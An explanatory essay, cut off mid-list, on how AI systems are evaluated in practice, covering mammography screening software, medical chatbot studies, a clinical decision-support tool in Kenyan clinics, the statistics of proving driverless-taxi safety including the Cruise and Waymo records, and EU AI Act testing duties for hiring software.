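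The objection has some force, but much of the delay was unavoidable because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The safety analysis also provided useful early results, showing within 18 months of the start that detection had not fallen. And MASAI also tested a way of dividing work between software and radiologists, which can outlast any one version of the software.

Lång and colleagues planned for updates by storing the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions on them. The two groups together had 600 cancers found at screening and about 175 interval cancers. If a new version lowered the score of a known cancer from 10 to 6, one reader instead of two would have examined that woman's mammograms. Before installing the update, a hospital would want to know how often this happened. Researchers could finish such a test in days. They would have to stop developers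 from tuning new versions to the stored images, because tuning would make the results unreliable.

But this test is also retrospective, so it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, or whether a woman whom only the new version flags has cancer. A staged study can provide some of this evidence. A hospital could introduce the update at one site, keep two readers for every image at first, and drop the second reader for low-risk images only if detection and false alarms held steady.

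A small study would catch a serious fault but not a modest one. Among 10,000 women, a 20% rise in interval cancers would mean about 21 cases instead of 18, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For a minor update, testing on stored images, a staged launch and continued monitoring are probably enough. If the update gives the software a new role, such as clearing low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them, the hospital should wait for a trial that counts interval cancers.

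## Medical chatbots tested alone, with users and in clinics

Transpara does one job on one kind of image, but people can ask a medical chatbot about any illness in any words, so it is much harder to decide what a test should contain. The usual test is a medical exam. Chatbots now pass these easily, but the results are less impressive when people have to use their advice.

### What an exam measures

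MedQA, the most widely used set of medical questions for language models, comes from licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers a choice of answers. This is a reasonable test of whether a model knows medicine, but the question's writer has already done much of a doctor's work by deciding which symptoms matter and describing them clearly. Written cases without answer choices are harder, but they also give the model the facts it needs.

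A benchmark has construct validity if its scores support claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 38% took material from human exams or other existing sources. Only 16% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results. Nearly half of the papers offered no evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

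Reusing exams to test AI models is risky because they are written for people. One example in the review is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles harder arithmetic. Medical exams may mislead in a similar way, since a written exam can't test whether the candidate can get the facts from a frightened patient.

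The review's percentages are approximate. Where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covered language models in general, and it may have missed benchmarks from companies and specialist journals. A weakly designed benchmark's scores aren't necessarily misleading. To find out, researchers have to compare them with what happens when people use the model.

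### Members of the public with a chatbot

Some of the same Oxford researchers made that comparison for medical advice, which one in six American adults seeks from a chatbot at least once a month. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illness at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each, they agreed on the best of five options, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant medical conditions for each scenario. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose an option and named the conditions that led to that choice.

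The researchers randomly assigned participants to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with a language model playing the user.

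| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a chatbot | about 47% | about 43% |

The 47% is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one (odds of 1 to 2), about 47% of the control group did (odds of 1.76 to 2).

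People with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who mostly searched the web, and no better at deciding what to do. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In the transcripts of their conversations with users, a relevant condition came up about 69% of the time, and fewer than 35% of users included one in their final answer.

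Users often left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users also had trouble telling which of the chatbots' suggestions were correct. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Users' final lists were 38.7% correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

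Some of the advice was also erratic. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another user was given the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the study lived in the UK.

Adam Mahdi, who runs the lab behind the study, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". His claim about medical knowledge is fair for naming conditions, but the models tested without users chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time.

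The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours answers that name many conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone chose one option. On that measure, the models alone beat the people using them by about 12 points, though for Llama 3 the difference could have been chance. The participants also weren't ill. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone reading a description, but they may be too worried to explain them well.

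### Simulated users as substitutes for people

Recruiting more than a thousand people is slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two quicker tests would have predicted their results. They first gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well their users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

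In the other test, the researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it ask one of the chatbots for help. These simulated users did much better than real people, and they were too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

An optimistic simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hardest. But when simulated users scored 10 points higher on the course of action in one scenario than in another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated users' scores had no relationship to real people's.

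These estimates are rough because they rest on ten scenarios per chatbot. The researchers also tried only one simulator with one set of instructions. A simulator that forgets symptoms and misreads advice as real users do might work better, but a developer would have to check it against real people before relying on it. Simulated users are still a cheap way to find bad answers before the public sees them, but they give poor estimates of how many people will end up with the right advice.

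### A safety check for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, provide most of the care. In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section such as symptoms, diagnosis or medicines. A green mark means GPT-4o has found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert appears on screen, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but still makes every decision.

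Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied the launch in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The study reports on 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its breakdown add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

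In March and April, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), but most of the errors remained. The study's figures imply that about 29% of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and that about 49% had a treatment error with the tool, compared with 57% without it.

About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That small gap could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Of those who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group got the medicines they wanted.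 Bad prescribing could therefore improve a clinic's reputation among its patients.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. The doctors were not told which clinicians had the tool, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased the ratings. A more serious weakness is that the doctors saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, typically about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement scores of 0.22 to 0.29.

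### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but clinicians often ignored it in the first month. Penda also ran the tool silently for the comparison group and measured the share of visits in each group that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little.

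Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had slowed down once many people were using it, so some advice arrived late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Staff also rewrote the instructions to GPT-4o so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't offer. From March, colleagues coached clinicians in using the tool, and Penda showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

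The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so some of the improvement may also be chance. The software improved around the time the coaching began, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, a clinic that bought the same model and used it without the coaching might well get the smaller benefit.

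In the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they did not yet appear reliably on screen.

### A trial that measured patients' health

In a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool made patients healthier. Their randomised trial included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

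The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference probably reversed after adjustment because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but 9% of those in the other.

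The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, far larger than the earlier study gave reason to expect. If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, a 13% reduction would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting a change that small would take roughly 45,000 patients in each group, and the trial had about 4,700. Most patients in primary care recover even after a poor decision, so a tool can prevent many errors without visibly changing how many patients get worse within two weeks.

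A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If she is right, the child benefited greatly, but a 14-day follow-up might not have detected that benefit.

Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a hospital research centre involved in the trial, announced the result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). That may be true, but the trial found no clear improvement in several decisions it checked separately, including antibiotic and malaria drug prescriptions and treatment for high blood pressure, though some of those comparisons involved few patients. The tool may have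 improved the clinicians' notes more than the care patients received.

The reviewers also checked 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only one in five cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect. No serious harm was traceable to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

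### Why the public and the clinicians got different results

Differences between the users could explain why the Oxford and Kenyan results differ, even though both involved GPT-4o. The Oxford participants had to work out which symptoms mattered, describe them and choose from a list of mostly wrong suggestions. A clinical officer has examined the patient, records the findings as part of the job and knows enough to reject some bad advice.

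Training doesn't explain everything. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. AI Consult also has a better interface. It reads the notes without being asked a question, and its instructions include Kenyan guidelines and what the clinics can provide.

Another difference is that GPT-4o checks a plan the clinician has already made, so if it overlooks a mistake, the patient is usually no worse off than without the tool. Someone using a chatbot alone at home may have no other plan. To learn which of these differences matters most, researchers could give clinicians an ordinary chat window, or give the public a tool that asks all the questions itself.

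All three studies used models first released in 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they tested none and consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The 2025 Penda study used two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, but only as graders. Their ratings agreed with the doctors' ratings slightly more than the doctors' ratings agreed with one another. However, the models' ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 22% and 19%, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the models' estimates may be higher because a language model had already influenced the notes being graded.

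Penda can replace GPT-4o in AI Consult without rebuilding the tool. Penda could first run the new model silently on the same notes and have doctors compare its alerts with GPT-4o's, then check whether clinicians act on the new alerts. A chatbot for the public is harder to test this way. A new model would ask different questions and users would give different answers, so old conversations can't show how new ones would go.

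## Driverless taxis and the number of miles needed to show safety

Doctors found treatment errors in about half of the Kenyan clinic visits they rated, so a few thousand visits were enough to show whether the software helped. Road deaths are far rarer. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless car five times as deadly as the average human driver would still have about a 95% chance of driving its first million miles without killing anyone.

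A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless taxis needs to know how much a clean record proves about their safety, and whether other evidence, such as the record of an earlier version, can make up for too few miles driven.

### How far a clean record goes

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so that result proves little. Its chance of passing 3,000 in a row is 5%, so an evaluator who sees 3,000 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

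To get the general rule, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

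Even that figure is optimistic, because it applies only if nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would kill three people on average in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet five times as safe would have about a 55% chance. If one person died, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would require data on about 96 deaths.

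Less severe outcomes take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than theirs. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car that avoids nearly all slow collisions in city traffic might still mishandle a rare situation and kill someone.

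### Older arguments from aviation

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to that chance.

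They show that testing alone can't establish this kind of reliability. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another *t* hours. To reach even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that rarely cause failures remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers increased the total running time nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

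Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited this argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and concluded that its basic message still held. They also objected to being read as setting a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the other evidence available, and for a driverless car much of that evidence is gathered before it reaches the road.

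### Adding what an assessor already believes

Bayesian statistics combines a prior belief with test results. The usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody really has all these probabilities, and when failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the invented ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them.

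Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that an emergency braking system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. Call this limit *b*. The engineers aimed for a stricter limit, *ε*, of once in 100,000. Before any trials, the assessor has confidence *θ* that they achieved it. After *n* trials without failure, the lowest confidence in *b* that is consistent with this belief is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

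The formula combines two pessimistic assumptions. If the engineers met their target, they only just met it, so the failure rate is exactly *ε*. If they missed it, the rate is just above *b*, which is high enough to make the claim false but low enough to go undetected through a lot of testing.

| Prior confidence that the engineers met their target | Clean trials needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
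| 10% | about 75,500 |
| 50% | about 51,000 |
| 90% | about 26,600 |
| 99% | none |

The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. At 50% prior confidence, the odds are 1 to 1, and the assessor needs 99 to 1. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by about 1.00009, so reaching 99 to 1 takes about 51,000 trials. At 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and only have to grow elevenfold.

An assessor who starts out 99% confident that the system meets the limit would approve it without a single trial. The arithmetic is correct, but the approval rests entirely on the prior. If the 99% came from the developer's good name, the approval would look like a statistical result even though it was based only on reputation. And if the assessor should have been only 90% confident, the chance that the system breaks the limit could be as high as one in ten.

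Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all *n* of its earlier uses. If the uses are independent and an observer starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next use succeeds is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). With no record, that chance is 50%. Five successes out of five raise it to 86%, which would cut the braking system's trials from about 51,000 to 31,000. Justifying 99% would take 98 successes in a row.

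Few developers have anything like that record, and even five successes are hard to prove. A success here is a system whose true failure rate is at most one in 100,000 uses, and showing this for one earlier system takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini add that the earlier products must closely resemble the new one, and that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

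Zhao and colleagues assume that the developer of a driverless car aims to make it a hundred times as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the developer succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as people, compared with 275 million under the ordinary calculation. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. Good prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but when the evidence is weak, this cautious method requires more miles than the ordinary one.

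After a single death, the same method requires far more driving, about 1.6 billion miles at 90% prior confidence. A car as safe as the developer hoped would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that it isn't that safe. The mileage figure depends on how close to perfect the assessor thinks a car could be, but it shows how much the requirement can depend on counting every failure.

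### Which miles count

These calculations assume that the test miles are a fair sample of the miles the car will drive in use. A company that tests in dry suburbs learns little about how its car handles snow or a crowded city centre, however far it drives. Miles driven in one city may count as evidence of safety in another, but only to the extent that an assessor has good reason to believe the second city is no more dangerous for the car.

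They also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a fleet drives the same 300 routes 100 times each, and whether a trip succeeds depends entirely on the route. The 30,000 trips then amount to only 300 independent trials, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Real trips fall somewhere between this case and full independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for doubts about independence in the calculation, and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number spread out.

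The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether a car should continue or intervene. The monitor can err by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. In one example, it makes two errors of each kind in 50,000 decisions. An assessor can't tell from a log that records only "four failures" how many dangers the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic results.

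Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a failure. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, including how other drivers would have reacted. Waymo's researchers have done this for test drives, but the answer always depends partly on the model they use.

### When the software changes

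Driverless cars get new software often, and strictly speaking the count of clean miles goes back to zero each time. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. For example, a change that removes a rare fault may introduce a common one. Restarting the count still seems wasteful, since an update usually changes only part of the system and engineers make it because they expect an improvement.

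Many safety rules rely on the idea that a new product is no worse than an old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give French railway law and the FDA's 510(k) clearance as examples. They found that nobody seemed to have worked out formally what an assessor can conclude from this belief.

Even strong confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one does not justify an equally low estimate of its failure rate before testing. Suppose the old system fails once in 10,000 uses, and an assessor is 99% sure that its replacement is no worse. The cautious estimate of the new system's failure rate is still about 1 in 100, because it allows for a 1% chance that the system fails every time. The assessor still has to test the new system, though testing can quickly rule out one that bad.

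Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one can't simply reuse the old system's probabilities. Suppose the old system fails either once in 10 uses or once in 100,000, with equal probability, and the new one passes 100 trials. If the assessor applies the same probabilities to the new system, the trials almost rule out the 1-in-10 rate, and the expected failure rate falls to about 1 in 79,000. But if the old system failed once in 10 uses, the new one might have reduced that only to once in 1,000, and a system with that rate would usually pass 100 trials. On that assumption, the expected failure rate after the trials is about 1 in 2,100, nearly 40 times as high.

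Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version of a driverless car would need. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs another 170 million. This last figure is higher than the old version's because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version's design had met the target, but is less confident about the update.

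In that calculation, extra clean miles driven by the old version can eventually lower confidence in the new one. The assessor hasn't said how the risk of the update making things worse depends on how safe the old version was. In the worst case, the update makes things worse exactly when the old version was excellent, and a very long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was excellent.

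Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this odd result with a stronger condition, that the assessor's confidence that the update did no harm must be the same however safe the old version really was. This can be reasonable if, for example, engineers add an independent monitor that can only make the car stop safely. Every extra clean mile in the old version then helps the case for the new one, but if the assessor is 90% confident that the update did no harm, even an endless clean record guarantees only 90% confidence in the new version. Higher confidence has to come from testing the new version itself.

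### Simulation, safety cases and staged deployment

Developers can't drive hundreds of millions of miles for every update, so they use simulation. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. A simulator can replay a near miss with thousands of variations and test every new version in the same dangerous scene without endangering anyone.

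But 10 billion simulated miles aren't equivalent to 10 billion real ones. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, but that the doubt was now about whether the test set-up was right. If a simulator's designers never thought of a situation, the car can drive any number of simulated miles without meeting it.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "these taxis are safe enough for this city", breaks it into smaller claims about braking, sensors, remote staff and so on, and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, an American standard, is a framework for checking such arguments for autonomous vehicles. A good safety case can justify the prior confidence in the formula above, particularly if the machine learning has simple backup safety systems that engineers can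 check thoroughly.

Turning the argument into a number is harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults, then lowering that figure to allow for doubts about the data. But the industry has not kept good records. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A safety case also can't entirely replace road tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every software version needs some road tests of its own.

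Staged deployment limits harm while evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose using the record of safe operation to decide how much to expand next. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior opinion, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a failure has a 91% chance (10 ÷ 11) of driving another million without one, but only a 9% chance (10 ÷ 110) of driving another 100 million. Small steps are therefore much easier to justify than a sudden launch in ten cities.

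Introducing driverless taxis in stages exposes people to some risk before anyone has shown that the cars are safe. Critics might say this makes the public test subjects, and pedestrians never agreed to take part. But keeping the cars off the road until other evidence is strong enough could also lead to more deaths, if they are safer than human drivers. With a staged introduction, a regulator can at least choose where the cars operate, keep each stage small and require full reports before the next.

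### What happened at Cruise

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, both followed a version of this path in San Francisco. They tested with employees behind the wheel, then removed the driver in parts of the city. In August 2023, California allowed both to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, after several crashes, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

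In September, Cruise reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions per mile than human ride-hail drivers. A million miles is enough to learn something about ordinary collisions, but nowhere near enough to show that the cars handled rare emergencies.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

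The software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and pulled over, which made her injuries worse. Pulling over after a crash is usually a sensible precaution, so this case is a good reason to doubt any claim that a new safety feature can only help.

Cruise told the federal regulator that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a 5-million-mile road test would have had a 5% to 39% chance of revealing the problem. A simulation of a person trapped under the car might have revealed it in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought to test that scenario.

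Cruise told reporters about the first impact but not the dragging. Its staff showed officials a video, but a law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had disrupted the video and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. On October 24, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

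The disclosure failure may have done more than the crash to end the business. It matters statistically because every method above depends on a complete count of failures. Once a regulator finds that a company has left out an important fact, it has to consider what else is missing, and millions of apparently clean miles become much weaker evidence of safety. Economists expect commercial punishment to keep sellers honest, but here it came only after someone had been badly hurt.

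### Waymo's crash record and its critics

Waymo has continued to expand and now has much more data. For years, California published counts of disengagements, occasions when a human driver took over from the software during testing. These counts are a misleading measure of safety because a company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads. Zhao and colleagues also reject basing a safety claim on a falling trend in disengagements, although the trend can help a company plan its testing.

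Federal crash reports are the other source. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these can contain unverified details and several reports of the same crash. They also omit the miles driven, so a large fleet can look worse than a small one just because it drives more. Recalls of medical devices can mislead in the same way when a device is widely used.

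Waymo's own studies are better because the company knows exactly how far its cars have driven. One study that Lin and colleagues discuss compares 7.14 million miles without a human driver against estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo cars had about 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Waymo's figures through September 2025 cover 127 million miles and show about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse.

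Those are large differences, and 127 million miles is plenty to compare injuries. The main difficulty is the data on human drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of human crashes go unreported, while a driverless car records every bump. Unless researchers correct for this, Waymo would look worse than it is on minor crashes, but too large a correction would make it look better than it is. The comparison also has to match the roads, weather and times of day. Lin and colleagues accept that an operator often has to be involved because it holds the data, but they want its methods to be open and outsiders to repeat the work where they can.

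The evidence on deaths is still much weaker. Even if nobody had died in those 127 million miles, the upper limit under the rule of three would be about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average in 2013. And people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. It would be unfair to blame the Waymo, but Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers counts all road deaths, regardless of fault. A comparison that leaves out deaths Waymo didn't cause must also leave out deaths the human drivers didn't cause.

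The record also combines many software versions and several cities, so it is better evidence about Waymo's past operations than about next month's software in a new city with winter snow. A long run of successful updates is good evidence that the company manages changes well, but it doesn't show that each new change is safe.

For example, in December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported cases caught on its buses' cameras, including some that happened after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Hardly any of these incidents would show up in a comparison of injury crashes, because no child was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US transport accidents, opened an investigation in January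 2026.

That same month, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation. Waymo said its car had braked to under 6 miles an hour, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The figure for the human driver comes from the company's own reconstruction, though it may well be right. An outside investigator with the sensor data could check the car's speed directly, then test how much the human-driver estimate changes under different assumptions about when the driver would have seen the child.

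## Hiring software and the developer's own declaration under European law

When hiring software turns down a good applicant, the mistake usually leaves no visible evidence, unlike a driverless taxi hitting someone, which leaves a crash to investigate. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to test hiring software before they sell it. In most cases, though, the developer runs the tests, judges the results and signs the declaration that the product complies.

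### Why hiring counts as high-risk

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for uses it calls high-risk. One is recruitment, including software used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". According to the Act's preamble, these systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination against women, certain age groups or disabled people. The harm is greater when hundreds of firms use the same program, because it can reject the same person at all of them, while a prejudiced recruiter harms only the applicants to one firm.

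The Act exempts hiring software from these duties if it does a narrow task and poses no significant risk, such as a tool that only copies CVs into a standard format. A tool that profiles applicants is always high-risk. The developer decides whether the exemption applies, but it must register the tool and write down its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see.

### What the developer has to test

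Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for recruitment software. The requirements fill seven articles, and three of these say most about testing:

- Article 9 requires tests before the system goes on sale or into service, against metrics and thresholds that the developer has fixed in advance and that suit the system's purpose.
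- Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. They have to reflect the people and places the system is for.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. The system also has to cope with errors in its inputs and resist outsiders who try to change its output.

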